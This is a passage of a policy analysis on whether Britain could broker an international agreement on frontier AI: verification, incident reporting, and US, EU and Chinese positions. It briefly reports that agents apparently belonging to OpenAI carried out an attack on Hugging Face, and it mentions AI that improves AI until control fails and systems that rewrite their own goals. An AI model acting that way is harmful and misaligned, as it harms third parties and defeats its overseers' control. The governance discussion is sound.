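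The Commission therefore needs the Compact less than Burnham does, at least for models on sale in Europe. But it has reason to want an agreement on models that companies keep for internal use, because its powers over them are doubtful. The call for control that von der Leyen endorsed in September also included a possible new institution to verify compliance, which is more ambitious than anything Burnham has proposed. Britain and the EU would make natural partners, but two groups of middle-sized countries writing separate texts could hinder each other.

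Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that such countries still follow the US by default when they have not built an alternative, despite growing distrust of it. Its example is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI. The initiative has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France dropped its opposition.

### What an agreement would need

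An agreement that limits what developers do needs a way to check that everyone is complying, unlike a declaration, which needs only signatures. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh, because anyone can copy a model onto another computer. Training requires large data centres, which are difficult to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity. But the same data centres also run models for customers, so a foreign observer can't easily tell what they are being used for. Inspectors with access to the company's records or the model itself would learn much more, including commercial and military secrets.

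A Cold War treaty suggests a way to start. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Robert Booth of The Guardian comparing Burnham's ambition to Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. In 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

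A first AI agreement could similarly cover incidents that cross borders. The victims know about these themselves, so a developer or government that stayed silent would risk exposure. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Such an agreement would still not cover Burnham's main worry, AI that builds better AI inside a laboratory, because that may have no outside victim until control has failed.

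Any agreement on frontier AI also needs American consent, because without the US it would leave out most of the leading developers. The G20 normally works by consensus, but its members can act without the US, as they did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the US boycotted the summit. A company might comply voluntarily, unless the White House objected, as it did to AISI's early testing in September. Stan (2026) quotes the explanation, "because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

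Washington would find it easiest to accept standards that resemble its own accord with the six companies. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Britain could propose that developers elsewhere do the same. But a Compact that went no further would mostly repeat promises companies have already made, and the auditors would still report to company boards. It would add more if AISI or another public body could see the audit results.

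China supports international rules in principle but prefers a different forum. Its foreign ministry said in September that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The G20 is smaller and easier to negotiate in but leaves out most of the countries whose support China seeks at the UN.

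Chinese experts also oppose any general slowdown. The Free Press Journal quotes Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reports and said that China and the US should agree on what counts as an AI accident. Both positions are closer to Burnham's than the headline suggests, since his first two guardrails concern control and reporting. Trust may be harder to establish. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that China was probably the country best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure. Beijing, in turn, has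 little reason to give its developers' secrets to a British institute that works with GCHQ.

### Sceptics and supporters

Chatham House (2026), the London foreign policy institute, argued in March that the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible". The US and China put national advantage first, while middle powers struggle to keep up. The institute advised governments to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and plan how to push for cooperation afterwards. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also saw weak international institutions and competition between states as serious obstacles. They recommended strengthening and coordinating existing bodies as the most realistic option.

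Supporters can point to Britain's last G20 presidency. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, Gordon Brown hosted the group's leaders in London, and they created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards for banks and markets. The board can't issue fines, but its members put the standards into their own laws and review one another's progress. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, now chairs it, and in November he called for more international cooperation on testing AI models.

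The comparison with 2009 is more encouraging about the method than the timing. In 2009 every leader taking part faced a crisis at home, and most already had a financial regulator that could apply what they agreed. In late 2026 the leaders disagreed about how serious the danger from AI was, and Britain had no regulator for frontier models.

Britain does have something to bargain with. In July another Chatham House publication, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), argued that AISI gives the country "international standing that capital cannot buy", and recommended working in coalitions. Many governments want to know whether the models their hospitals and banks use are dangerous, and few can find out for themselves. AISI could offer them its tests if they agreed to share incident reports and adopt common standards. Such an arrangement would be worth having even without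 China, although it would depend on American companies continuing to give AISI access to their models.

A general declaration in Manchester looks achievable, because all four powers signed one at Bletchley and both Xi and Burnham already say that humans must stay in control. A binding agreement with inspections looks very unlikely by November 2027. An intermediate agreement could define a serious AI incident and commit countries to warning others affected within a day or so. It would need no foreign inspectors and would not slow anyone's research. If Burnham can get the US and China to extend their own channel to other G20 members, he will have achieved more than the Bletchley Declaration did. A serious attack during 2027 could make governments willing to go further or lead them to blame each other.
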